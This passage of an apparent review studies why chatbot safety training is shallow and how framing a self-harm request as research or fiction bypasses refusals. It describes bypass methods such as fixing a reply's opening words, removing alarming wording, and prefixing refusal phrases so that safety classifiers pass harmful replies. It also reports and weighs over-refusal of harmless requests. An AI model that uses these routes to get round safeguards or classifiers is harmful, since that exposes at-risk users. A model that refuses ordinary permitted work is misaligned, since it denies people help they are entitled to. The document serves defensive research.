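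Bach and colleagues propose a different reason. An early token affects the prediction of every token that follows, so many terms of the loss adjust the parts of the model that shape it, while a late token contributes only its own term. They argue this from the structure of the loss and don't derive how large the effect should be. Preference data may add to the imbalance. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (not the group that named shallow safety alignment) say in *Shallow Preference Signals* that whatever distinguishes the better reply in a pair is often concentrated in its early tokens. Training on such pairs puts little pressure on the model to change what it does later.

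The most general account covers reinforcement learning. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers how much harm to expect from a reply after its first t tokens, averaged over all the ways it might continue. Call this hₜ. Each new token can raise it, lower it or leave it alone. Young proves that the gradient of the total expected harm is:

∇E[harm] = Σₜ E[Cov(hₜ, ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))]

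Here ∇ is the gradient, E is an average over replies, and Cov is covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities vary together. The right-hand side has one term for each position, which is large if the choice of token there affects the expected harm and zero if it doesn't.

Suppose the expected harm from a request is 0.5 before the model writes anything. A refusal opening lowers it to 0, and an agreeing opening raises it to 1. Nothing the model writes afterwards can change the outcome, so every later term in the training signal is zero. Young calls the last position at which harm is still undecided the "harm horizon", and shows that training of this kind sends no signal beyond it. More data or longer training wouldn't help, because the model already does what the objective rewards. Making refusal depend on more than the opening words would need a different objective.

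The conclusion is only as strong as the premise that the opening decides the outcome. If some replies begin by agreeing and then refuse, later tokens also affect the outcome and training can act on them, though Young shows that the training signal weakens as less remains to be decided. The situation is also circular. The model has never learned to change course, so the opening settles the outcome, which in turn keeps the model from learning to change course.

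Several of the limits Young describes are especially relevant to framing bypasses. The analysis holds the request fixed, and Young notes that a model could be deep on the requests it was trained on and shallow on unfamiliar ones. The analysis also covers only a single reply, so it leaves out conversations in which a model refuses in one turn and complies in the next.

Young's treatment of KL divergence is a useful check on the measurements described earlier. A model uses the same parameters at every position in a reply, so training aimed at the opening also shifts the later text somewhat. Young predicts that this shift makes the model no better at recovering, that is, at starting to refuse partway through a harmful reply. If so, a high divergence late in a reply, like the one that *SAVeR²* reports, would not by itself prove that a model can recover. Young recommends measuring recovery directly,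 by finding the probability that the model starts to refuse at several points in a harmful reply.

### How much a small change in the opening can do

In October 2026, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) published striking evidence that a reply's first words affect whether it is harmful. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, they tested the smaller Olmo 3 base model on 200 unsafe requests, with eight replies to each. When the model generated its own opening, 27.3% of the replies were harmful. When the researchers fixed the first few tokens, the rate ranged from 0.1% to 56.5%, depending on the tokens. In one comparison, changing only the whitespace and punctuation before the same word moved the rate from 42.4% to 0.2%.

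A difference in spacing doesn't make a request more or less acceptable. Wang and colleagues think an opening affects the reply because it tends to occur in certain kinds of training document, and the model continues in the style of those documents. They tested this for mathematics by replacing a common opening word in the training data with an unrelated one and retraining the model. The unrelated word then triggered careful reasoning. The evidence for refusals is less direct. After a given opening, the model's internal activations resembled those for a particular kind of training document, such as refusals or written-out reasoning.

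The mathematics results also suggest that safety training is not the only kind of training whose effects are concentrated at the start of a reply. Fixing two tokens raised the base model's score on a standard test from 42% to 78%, while a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. When Wang and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the divergence peaked in the first two positions. Training seems to select easily among things a base model can already do, and the opening is a convenient place to make that selection.

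A model whose refusals are "shallow", meaning that they depend on the first words of the reply, may still be judging the request. The opening with the 0.1% harmful rate made the model refuse nearly everything, including 89.1% of harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones. With the opening that scored 0.2% in the spacing comparison, the model refused only about 4% of those harmless requests, slightly fewer than when it chose its own opening. In the examples that Wang and colleagues print, the model considers the request before deciding. The first words can therefore start an assessment as well as a stock refusal.

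These results come from a base model, and an aligned chatbot may be much less sensitive to spacing. They also vary between models. The opening that made Olmo more selective made two Qwen3 base models refuse fewer unsafe requests. Base models have also changed since 2024. Olmo refused 56.3% of the unsafe requests with no refusal training and no fixed opening. When a base model refuses this often, refusal training has less to change, even at the opening, so comparisons with older models are harder to interpret.

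### A worked example

The rate of harmful replies to framing bypasses depends on two probabilities. Let p be the chance that a reply begins with something other than a refusal, and q the chance that such a reply goes on to be harmful. If replies that begin with a refusal never turn harmful, this rate is p × q.

Suppose that a model gives a non-refusal opening to a direct request 2% of the time, and that a new stated purpose raises this to 60%. Suppose also that 90% of the replies that begin this way turn harmful, and that deeper training, meaning training that teaches a model to turn back partway through a reply, could cut the 90% to 20%. These numbers are invented, and the results are:

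| Request | Non-refusal opening | Harmful replies if 90% of those turn harmful | Harmful replies if 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Reframed | 60% | 54% | 12% |

The model looks safe on the direct request, where fewer than 2% of its replies are harmful. The reframing raises that to 54%, although it doesn't change how the model continues a reply once it has begun. In its strongest form, the view is that a model can do well on every plain test because p, the chance that it begins to comply, is tiny, while q, the chance that it goes on to give a harmful reply once it has begun, stays dangerously high. Those tests hardly measure q, and anything that raises p then produces more harmful replies.

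Deeper training would reduce the harmful rate under reframing from 54% to 12%, but it wouldn't make the reframing less likely to work. The reframing would still multiply the harmful rate by 30, and 12% is far above the model's original 1.8%. If developers instead kept the model's openings steady, so that the reframing raised p only to 5%, the harmful rate would be 4.5% without any deeper training.

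The example also shows why ordinary training might leave q so high. With the direct request, only two replies in a hundred get past the opening, so the model has few chances to learn what to do after it. With the reframed request, 60 do. If 54 of those turn harmful and six don't, a grader can compare the two kinds, and by Young's reasoning the training signal should reach further into the reply. Adding reframed requests to the training set might therefore make a model better at refusing after the opening, as well as at recognising such requests.

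The 90% may be too pessimistic. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, supplying the start of a harmful answer led to a harmful reply at most 57% of the time, and with that figure the reframed rate would be about 34%. However, their test differs somewhat from reframing because they supplied words from an answer that was harmful by design, while a chatbot that responds to a new purpose writes its own opening. That opening might lead to an overview of prevention research as easily as to something dangerous.

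### Whether the argument carries over to self-harm

Qi and colleagues tested small models from 2023 and 2024 on requests covering misuse in general, and they give no separate figure for self-harm. The later measurements by Bach, Lyu and Wang and their colleagues also use general requests, on newer models of similar size. The results are still relevant, since the gradient arguments depend on how models learn and not on the subject of the request. But none of these experiments includes a person who discloses a wish to die and then changes the subject to research.

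The idea of a refusal opening also fits self-harm less well. The argument is clearest when a model refuses in one stock phrase, as the 2024 models did about 96% of the time. Newer models vary more. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified how 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, responded to 200 harmful requests across 14 categories. They use one label for refusals that give an explanation before any refusing phrase, and another for replies that decline without saying so directly. They also warn that a condemning tone may make people feel ashamed when the subject is sensitive.

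A good reply to someone in distress may well open with sympathy, and OpenAI asks for something close to that in its rules for its models. The same sympathetic sentence could precede a crisis line or information that the model should have withheld. In conversations about self-harm, the first words may therefore predict the rest of the reply less well than they did for Llama-2, and a well-behaved model has to decide later in the reply what to provide.

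A larger gap is that a framing bypass changes the request, whereas Qi and colleagues changed the beginning of the reply. The probability of each token in the reply depends on the request, so a new purpose can affect the fifth sentence as directly as the first word. The new purpose may change the first words, which then shape the rest of the reply, as this view holds, or the model may treat the whole exchange as academic and give the same answer whatever its first words are.

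*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the first possibility can happen. In two open models asked about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, changing only the form of a request could keep a refusal opening from ever becoming likely. The change did not give the request a new stated purpose, but it does show that a request's wording can affect the opening without anyone editing the reply, a link that Qi and colleagues' experiments leave out.

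Even with that link in place, the view doesn't explain why a stated purpose should have such an effect. On this view, little prevents a harmful reply once the model has begun to comply, but the model might begin to comply because the prompt no longer contains some alarming word, or because it treats researchers as entitled to an answer. The view also doesn't predict the behaviour of the paid version of ChatGPT in Schoene and Canca's study, which refused partway through the suicide script. That refusal should have made another more likely, since models tend to stay consistent with their earlier turns, but the repeated academic purpose evidently outweighed it.

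### What a direct test would measure

The harmful-reply rates from existing tests can't separate p from q. For example, Kimi K2 gave far more harmful replies when Stamatis and colleagues added a benign purpose. The model could have produced the same figures by beginning more of its replies without refusing, or by beginning them much as before and then going further.

A direct test would compare the chance of a refusal opening across matched pairs of self-harm requests, one plain and one with a stated purpose. With an open model, researchers can calculate this chance from the model's probabilities. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does something similar for general requests to a small Llama model, using the probability of one common refusal phrase. That phrase accounted for about 88% of the model's refusals. But given one request that the model refused and one that it answered,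 the measure ranked the refused one higher only about 76% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A single phrase would probably do worse for self-harm requests, where refusals open more gently. Sampling many replies and having clinicians judge whether each has begun to withhold the dangerous part would be more reliable.

The test would also need to compare how replies to the plain and reframed requests continue after the same opening. If they are equally harmful, the framing works through the first words. If the reply to the reframed request is still more harmful, the framing also affects the rest of the reply. Researchers could also supply a refusal opening after the reframed request. If the view is right, the model would then go on to refuse, as the base models did in 2024. If it soon started answering anyway, the first words would matter less than Qi and colleagues suppose.

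The same test should include Young's measure. Researchers would record how likely the model is to switch to refusing at several points in a reply that has started to go wrong, with and without an earlier disclosure of risk in the conversation. If a model switches less often when the user has claimed a benign purpose, the problem extends beyond the first words of the reply. The test would have to cover several current models, because Olmo and Qwen3 responded so differently to the same few tokens. It would show where in a reply a framing takes effect, but researchers would need a separate measurement to determine whether the model still represents the danger internally while it answers.

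## The view that refusal depends on surface cues in the request

Even if the first words of a reply largely decide whether it becomes a refusal, those words depend on the request, and on one view they depend mostly on its wording. The harmful requests in training data tend to contain alarming words, so a model can learn to refuse when those words appear without learning what makes a request dangerous. Such words are surface cues, features of wording that tend to accompany harmful requests but don't make them harmful. A request for the same information in an academic or literary style leaves out these cues, so the model answers even though the danger is the same.

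In an example from OpenAI, o3 answered a neutrally worded question but refused a more sinister version of it, as this view predicts. But most of the systematic evidence comes from the opposite mistake, where models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process only wants to stop a program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions like this one, which resemble unsafe requests because of figures of speech, words with two meanings or eight other kinds of similarity. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts made by changing a few words, such as by replacing the process with a person. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless questions alone.

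With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. A Mistral model with no safety instructions refused almost none of the harmless questions, but it fully answered 64% of the unsafe ones.

Röttger and colleagues called the cause "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to particular words. They suspected that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in harmful requests during Llama 2's safety training. They couldn't check this because Meta had not published the training data.

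One result from Röttger and colleagues is hard to reconcile with framing bypasses. Some of their harmless questions placed an alarming act inside a game, a sport or a film. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of these 25 questions and partly refused the other, even though most of its replies showed that it had recognised the setting. In a framing bypass, a fictional setting gets the model to answer despite the alarming words, but here the setting did not prevent refusal. Röttger and colleagues even suggest that some refusals of this kind may be worth tolerating, to stop users from getting harmful answers by calling a request fiction.

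Current models rarely refuse the harmless questions in XSTest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates of 0.4% to 2.8% on that test, although models still refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the questions in FalseReject, a newer harmless set. Some apparent over-refusal comes from filters. On another hard set, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused only a further 6.2%. If framing bypasses came from the crude reaction to words that XSTest detects, they should have become rare as that reaction did. In Stamatis and colleagues' 2026 tests, though, a stated purpose still made a large difference to how some models responded. This comparison across separate studies is loose, but it suggests that crude keyword reactions don't fully explain the bypasses.

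Over-refusal also occurs in conversations about self-harm. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Depending on the dataset, Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts and Llama-3.1-8B with 9.5% to 19%, while most of the other models almost always engaged. To investigate, Goel and colleagues computed a "refusal direction" from the models' internal activations:

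d = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Goel and colleagues calculated d without any suicide or self-harm requests, yet a post's position along d predicted fairly well whether Phi-4-mini or Llama would refuse it. When they removed the d component from Phi-4-mini's activations, explicit refusals fell from between 20% and 31% to under 1% in samples chosen to include many refusals. Whatever produces refusals of harmful requests in general evidently also helps produce these refusals. They point out that this doesn't prove the models mistake a disclosure for a harmful request. On one dataset, removing the refusals also raised the share of Phi-4-mini's replies with at least one flagged problem from 44.7% to 71.4%.

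### How training ties wording to refusal

XSTest showed a pattern in finished models. Two 2026 studies trained models themselves, so they could observe how the pattern arises.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of harmful requests from a safety training set and keep the rest, such as the everyday activities mentioned and the phrasing of a plea for help. They call what remains a refusal trigger. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 3.6% of these harmless triggers. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and it still refused 71% when ordinary examples carried 80% of the weight in training.

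The 100% refusal rate is weak evidence, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse anything. The 71% rate is more informative because it fell as GPT-4o's rewrites of the triggers moved further from the wording in the training data, reaching 45% for the loosest version.

Xue and colleagues then compared a Llama 2 model's activations for harmless requests with its activations for the triggers nearest to them. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, and averaged it over the later layers. The harmless requests that the model wrongly refused were closer to triggers than the ones it answered. This is a correlation, and the model had again learned from refusals alone, but it suggests that refusal spreads to requests that generally resemble a trigger as well as to those that share its exact words.

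This Llama 2 model had learned from replies that open with a few words of agreement and then refuse, the kind of training Qi and colleagues recommend for deeper alignment. The same method still raised its refusal rate on the triggers from 22% to 67%, even with ordinary examples mixed in. Training a model to recover from a bad start evidently doesn't prevent it from associating harmless wording with refusal. This is to be expected, because dependence on a reply's opening words and dependence on a request's wording are different kinds of shallowness.

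Wording can't explain every refusal in these experiments. After safety training that included a standard set of roughly 22,000 ordinary instructions, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, which have little in common with harmful requests. When Xue and colleagues replaced the ordinary instructions with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers, the refusal rate fell to 1%, but the model's compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Some of its safety may have depended on refusing wording that the new examples trained it to accept.

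Kim and Kim (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Refuse without Refusal*. A typical refusal in training data has a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") followed by an explanation. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B base model on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. They included the stock statement in about 51 of the 256 refusals, only where the request contained a chosen keyword, and gave just the explanation in the rest. They repeated this for five keywords, then asked each model 50 harmless questions containing each keyword.

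| Word in the harmless questions | Answered, no stock statements in training | Answered, statements tied to this word | Answered, statements tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

Each model became less willing to answer harmless questions containing its own keyword. Because the requests and explanations were the same throughout, this is good evidence that training can attach refusal to a particular word. The effects are modest, though, and the drop for "kill" is three questions out of 50. "Money" is an exception, because answers to those questions fell in every version and only the last six points of the drop are specific to the keyword.

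Kim and Kim's other comparisons connect this view with the view that refusal depends on the first words of the reply. When every harmful request in training received a reply that began with a stock statement, the model answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions. It answered 60% when the statement came at the end, and 71% when there was no statement. Compliance with harmful requests stayed low throughout, at 2% to 6%. A fixed opening that contained no refusal, only a line thanking the user for asking, also lowered the share of harmless questions answered, to 44%. A uniform opening may encourage the model to choose its first words from a few conspicuous cues in the request, which would make refusal depend on both those cues and the first words.

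### How much one word can change

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of single words in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. When they added an unrelated alarming word to the end of prompts that the models had answered, the refusal rate rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In the model they studied most closely, Qwen3.5-4B, a word at the start of a prompt raised the rate by 32 points and one at the end by 30.

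To see what these words have in common, they compared the model's activations just before it began its reply. For a prompt p and an alarming word w, the change is:

D(p, w) = h(p with the alarming word) − h(p with a neutral word)

Here h is the activation. They split the change into parts:

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

The first part, μ, is the average change over 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words. The other parts, A, B and I, are specific to the prompt, the word and their combination, respectively. In Qwen3.5-4B, μ accounted for about 30% of the squared size of the change and B for only 15%, so different alarming words shift the model's activations in much the same way. Adding 1.5 times μ to the activations, with the text unchanged, raised refusal by 4 to 39 points in all eight models.

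This sensitivity, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a model's "fear" of a word, is not always a blind reaction. When they attached the ten words with the largest effects to harmless prompts, the model treated the extra word as part of the request in 98.6% of the resulting refusals. It had misread the request, and refusing would have been reasonable if its reading had been right. Zhang and colleagues did not compare models before and after safety training, so their results don't show that refusal training created the sensitivity. The experiments by Xue and Kim and their colleagues are better evidence for that.

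### The same shortcut in safety classifiers

Safety classifiers can learn a similar shortcut from the wording of replies. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audited WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for these classifiers, and found that none of its 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts was labeled "harmful". A classifier trained on this data could therefore learn to treat any reply with refusal wording as safe, whatever else it contains.

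Feng and colleagues tested nine classifiers by adding a refusal phrase to otherwise unchanged harmful replies. For the most affected classifier, at least one of three phrases changed the verdict from harmful to safe on 59% of the replies. On another test set, putting a refusal phrase at the start of a reply changed 38% of that classifier's verdicts, while putting an unrelated sentence there changed under 1%. Two classifiers whose training data included more varied safe replies were much less affected, at about 5% each. This difference supports the idea that the training data caused the problem, though the classifiers also differed in other ways.

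This concerns the wording of replies, so it doesn't explain why a model answers a reframed request. But a product's filter might pass a reply that declines politely and then gives the harmful information anyway, and a developer who used such a classifier as the grader in reinforcement learning might reward those replies. In conversations about self-harm, the same may be true of replies that combine concern with harmful content. However, Feng and colleagues tested phrases of refusal, and expressions of sympathy might not have the same effect.

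### From causing refusal to causing compliance

Together, these experiments establish that words can cause refusal, but not that removing or outweighing those words causes a model to comply with a dangerous request, as a framing bypass requires.

A simple scoring rule shows the difference. Suppose a model refuses whenever the following score reaches 1:

score = a × W + b × D − c × P

W is 1 if the request contains alarming wording, D is 1 if a full answer would be dangerous, and P is 1 if the user states a benign purpose. Otherwise each is 0. The model learns the weights a, b and c. Real models are far more complicated, and the numbers below are invented. Both models have a = 1.2 and c = 0.7, but model A has b = 1.2 and model B has b = 0.4.

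| Request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, alarming wording | 1.2, refuses | 1.2, refuses |
| Dangerous, alarming wording | 2.4, refuses | 1.6, refuses |
| Dangerous, neutral wording | 1.2, refuses | 0.4, answers |
| Dangerous, alarming wording, benign purpose | 1.7, refuses | 0.9, answers |

The models over-refuse equally, but only model B answers dangerous requests when just the wording or just the stated purpose changes. XSTest's harmless questions reveal a, the weight on wording, but almost nothing about b, the weight on the danger itself. The weight on a stated purpose, c, matters separately. Even model A would answer a dangerous request that had both neutral wording and a benign stated purpose, because the score would be 0.5.

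Direct evidence for the view that refusal depends on surface cues is limited and mixed. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the most influential word in harmful prompts with a milder synonym, refusal fell by 8 to 23 points. But a safety classifier's harmfulness score for the replies rose by at most 0.04, so many of the extra answers were apparently not dangerous. Feng and colleagues found that refusal wording can mislead this classifier, but this probably matters little here because the extra answers contained no refusal. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) varied harm and alarming wording independently and found that refusal depended mainly on harm. Wording had a smaller effect, which showed up as over-refusal of harmless requests. Golchin and Wetter (2026) report a much larger effect in *Intent Laundering*. After they removed the alarming wording from one dataset, average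 compliance across ten models rose from about 4% to 88%, though their rewriting changed more than the wording.

The idea of a surface cue also applies less well to self-harm than to killing a Python process. For about a quarter of the harmful prompts, Zhang and colleagues found no harmless-sounding word that kept the meaning, and "self-harm" is one of their examples. A word that names the danger is not strictly a surface cue, because a model that reacts to it is reacting to what the request is about.

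They also tried adding 24 words that they expected to reassure a model, in six groups that included words associated with education, professional work and fiction. No group reliably lowered refusal. The fiction group lowered it most, by 2.9 points, which could easily be chance. Words that name a style of writing did lower refusal of harmful prompts, by about 19 points, so register can matter. But if words associated with education or fiction have little effect alone, a stated purpose probably lowers refusal more through what it claims than through its vocabulary.

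### When the alarming words stay in the conversation

The view that refusal depends only on keywords has the most trouble explaining cases where the user has disclosed a risk of self-harm. The disclosure stays in the conversation throughout Schoene and Canca's scripts, as does the original question in Stamatis and colleagues' before-and-after test. To explain these results, the keyword view must add that later text affects refusal more than earlier text.

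Earlier text may keep its influence as a conversation continues. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a word at the start of a prompt had about as much effect as one at the end, although the tests used single messages, not long conversations. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) looked at whole conversations with one model. In its first reply, the model acknowledged the risk 85% of the time when the user mentioned past self-injury without suicidal intent, but only 27% of the time when the user mentioned past suicidal thoughts. As users disclosed more, the odds of an acknowledgement rose by 62% roughly every two turns. The effects of disclosures thus seem to add up over a conversation, at least when nothing else in it counteracts them. But a model can acknowledge a risk and still give a harmful answer, and this result doesn't show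 what happens after a user claims an academic purpose.

Supporters of the view could reply that academic wording is itself a surface cue that models have learned to associate with being helpful. Training data probably contains many scholarly questions with full answers, just as it contains many alarming requests with refusals. Kim and Kim's method could test this in reverse, by pairing academic wording on harmless subjects with full answers and checking whether the model then withholds less in response to dangerous requests worded the same way.

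A second comparison would separate the effect of academic wording from that of a stated research purpose. Researchers could give a model one version of a request that states the purpose in everyday words, and another that uses academic vocabulary but gives no reason for asking. If the vocabulary alone weakens refusal, the surface-cue view is right about framing bypasses. If only the stated purpose weakens it, the model is responding to what users say about themselves, and training it on more varied wording would probably not help much.

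## The view that ambiguous context is to blame, not shallow training

On the first-words and surface-cue views, a framing bypass reflects a defect in how a model learned to refuse. On a third view, many bypasses are wrong judgements in hard cases, and some aren't mistakes at all. Prevention researchers, clinicians, novelists and people worried about a relative ask many of the same questions as someone at risk, sometimes in the same words. A chatbot can't identify who is typing, so a developer who wants it to help the researcher or the relative has to accept that it will sometimes answer someone in danger.

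### What developers permit

OpenAI (2025) accepts in its Model Spec that a model may give information it "would refuse to provide in a different framing". In its example, a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could use the same list. OpenAI admits that this isn't ideal, but thinks withholding everything with a possible bad use would be impractical. It treats any resulting harm as misuse by the user, which it can punish by acting against their account. On this reasoning, some framing bypasses are intended behaviour. The reasoning is weaker for self-harm, because the person who misuses the information is also the person it hurts, and closing their account doesn't protect them.

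OpenAI wants its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. In its rules on illegal activity, it also tells them never to ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Anthropic takes a different approach to self-harm, testing whether Claude asks clarifying questions in longer conversations. People can lie in reply, but a question gives someone in distress a chance to say so.

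OpenAI's position on fiction about suicide depends on the user's age. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025), the company's chief executive, wrote that ChatGPT should not give instructions for suicide by default, but should help an adult who wants to write a story depicting a suicide. For users under 18, OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm even in creative writing. Altman acknowledged that some of the company's principles conflict and that not everyone would agree with how it had resolved those conflicts.

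Under these rules, ChatGPT should help a 30-year-old with a story that it should decline to write for a 15-year-old. A tester who sees it write the story can't tell whether it has failed without knowing what age the system had assigned to the user. OpenAI confirmed in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) that it applies the under-18 rules when a user's age is uncertain and lets adults verify their age. It also promised to put teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals. So OpenAI is cautious when it is unsure of a user's age, but gives users the benefit of the doubt about their intent. This makes some sense because users can't prove their intent the way adults can prove their age.

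OpenAI's rules limit this permission to answer. They prohibit detailed, actionable steps for activities that could harm people, even when the question is informational or historical, and they allow no "good cause" exception for research. If someone with an acceptable goal asks for prohibited help, the model should decline and suggest something else. It can therefore give a user who cites research an overview of the subject, but it shouldn't give them instructions. By this standard, the replies that a doctor judged potentially lethal in Schoene and Canca's study were failures whoever was asking. However, this version of the rules came out in October 2025, after those tests, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI wants now than of what it had trained GPT-4o to do.

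OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A new part covers how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what a user intends, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in both philosophy and practice, so the 2025 text is probably still a fair guide. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the new examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, because several considerations all support the same answer. The considerations conflict when a user discloses risk and then gives an academic purpose for a request.

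Anthropic describes users' intentions in these conversations as "often genuinely ambiguous", and its published scores give some indication of where the difficulty lies. On single messages with a clear risk, the three Claude 4.5 models responded appropriately 98.6% to 99.3% of the time, and they refused at most 0.075% of benign requests. Anthropic gave no score for ambiguous requests, which include those involving fiction and research. In longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%. The older Opus 4.1 did so in 56%, although it had scored 97.2% on the clear single messages.

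The lower scores in longer conversations fit the idea that context is the hard part. They don't show that the models gave away too much, because the longer tests also penalize models for refusing too readily or pushing crisis resources too hard. But the improvement from 56% to 86% counts against the strongest form of the ambiguity view. If nobody could tell what the right response was, a newer model could hardly have improved so much. A better model could evidently resolve at least some of the apparent ambiguity.

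### Competing training goals

The idea that a chatbot's training can give it conflicting goals is older than these policies. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first, "competing objectives", applies when a prompt makes a model's training to follow instructions and produce plausible text conflict with its training to be safe. One of their examples was an instruction to begin the reply with an agreeable phrase, which links their account to the view that refusal depends on the first words. The second reason, "mismatched generalization", is closer to the surface-cue view. It applies when a model can understand a kind of input that its safety training never covered.

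Competing objectives are a natural way to describe a framing bypass, because a research purpose gives the model a new reason to help without removing its reason to withhold. But Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt used this idea to explain deliberate attacks, and they regarded the results as failures. People who blame ambiguous context go further and argue that helpfulness should sometimes take priority.

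The scoring rule in the discussion of surface cues had a weight, c, that lowered a model's tendency to refuse when the user stated a benign purpose. On the ambiguity view, c should be above zero, and the difficulty is deciding how large it should be and whether it should shrink after a disclosure. Training can teach a model this directly only if it includes conversations with both a disclosure and a later benign purpose. A model that has seen few such conversations has to extrapolate from the many plain requests for harmful information and ordinary research questions it has seen. Safe completion doesn't remove the difficulty, because a grader still has to decide how safe a reply is for this particular user.

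### How much a stated purpose should count

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives a rough idea of how far a new purpose ought to reassure a model. In terms of odds, it is:

odds of risk after a message = odds of risk before it × (chance that someone at risk would send it ÷ chance that someone not at risk would send it)

Suppose that 0.1% of the people who ask about this subject are at risk, so the odds that a given user is at risk are 1 to 999. Suppose also that someone at risk is 200 times more likely to say they intend to self-harm than someone who isn't, who might write it to test the chatbot or as a line of dialogue. When a user says this, the odds rise to 200 to 999, a probability of 200/1,199, or about 17%.

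The user now says the inquiry is academic. Suppose that, among people who have made such a disclosure, those at risk are half as likely to add this as those who aren't. The odds fall to 100 to 999 and the probability to 100/1,099, or about 9%. The numbers are invented, but they show what the ambiguity view gets right and wrong. A stated academic purpose is evidence, and a model should lower its estimate in response. But the new estimate is still about 91 times the original 0.1%.

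For the claim of an academic purpose to cancel the disclosure completely, people who aren't at risk would have to be 200 times as likely to make it as people who are. That is implausible for a claim that takes no effort to make. In a framing bypass, the user also makes the claim after a refusal, when someone at risk has a reason to invent one, so even "half as likely" may give the claim too much weight.

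Whether the model should answer also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that answering someone at risk is K times as harmful as withholding the same answer from someone who isn't. Withholding then does less expected harm whenever the odds that the user is at risk are higher than 1 to K. If K is 100, the model should withhold once the risk passes about 1%. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the user gives a hint that someone at risk is 20 times as likely to give as someone who isn't.

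| What the user has revealed | Risk before the academic purpose | Risk after it |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of risk | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Hinted risk | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Disclosed risk | 17% | 9% |

Someone who has shown no sign of risk is far below the 1% threshold, so an answer is defensible. This reasoning fits a policy like the one in OpenAI's shoplifting example, where a model is designed to refuse one version of a request and answer another. It may also explain part of the variation between models on the clinicians' 30 questions about suicide, since two developers with the same view of the risks could choose different values of K. It doesn't justify giving detailed instructions, because K would be much higher for those than for an overview of research.

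The hinted case falls almost exactly on the threshold, so a slightly different guess about any of the numbers could put it on either side. OpenAI's policies also conflict here. The company wants a model to treat strongly suggestive context much like an explicit statement. In one of its examples, a user who has just described losing a job asks an ordinary practical question, and the approved reply expresses concern without answering the question. But OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to help adults write fiction about suicide. Both policies apply to an adult who sounds hopeless and then asks for such a story, which may partly explain why Transluce found newer models still writing these stories.

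Answering is much harder to defend after a disclosure. At a risk of 9%, answering does less expected harm only if K is below about ten. A developer would have to believe that giving dangerous information to someone at risk is less than ten times as bad as denying it to a student who could look elsewhere. Few people would accept that for information that could contribute to a death.

OpenAI's rules on illegal activity reflect similar reasoning. A model should refuse a user who has stated an illegal purpose, even if it would give anyone else the same information. For example, a model may do a simple geometry calculation about a weapon for a user who is just asking, but not for one who says they want to build the weapon. OpenAI also counts it as a violation if the model declines to help with the stated purpose but then does the calculation. The section on self-harm doesn't state this rule, although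 its ban on enabling self-harm supports the same approach. Stating the rule there would remove one source of real ambiguity.

### The cost of too much caution

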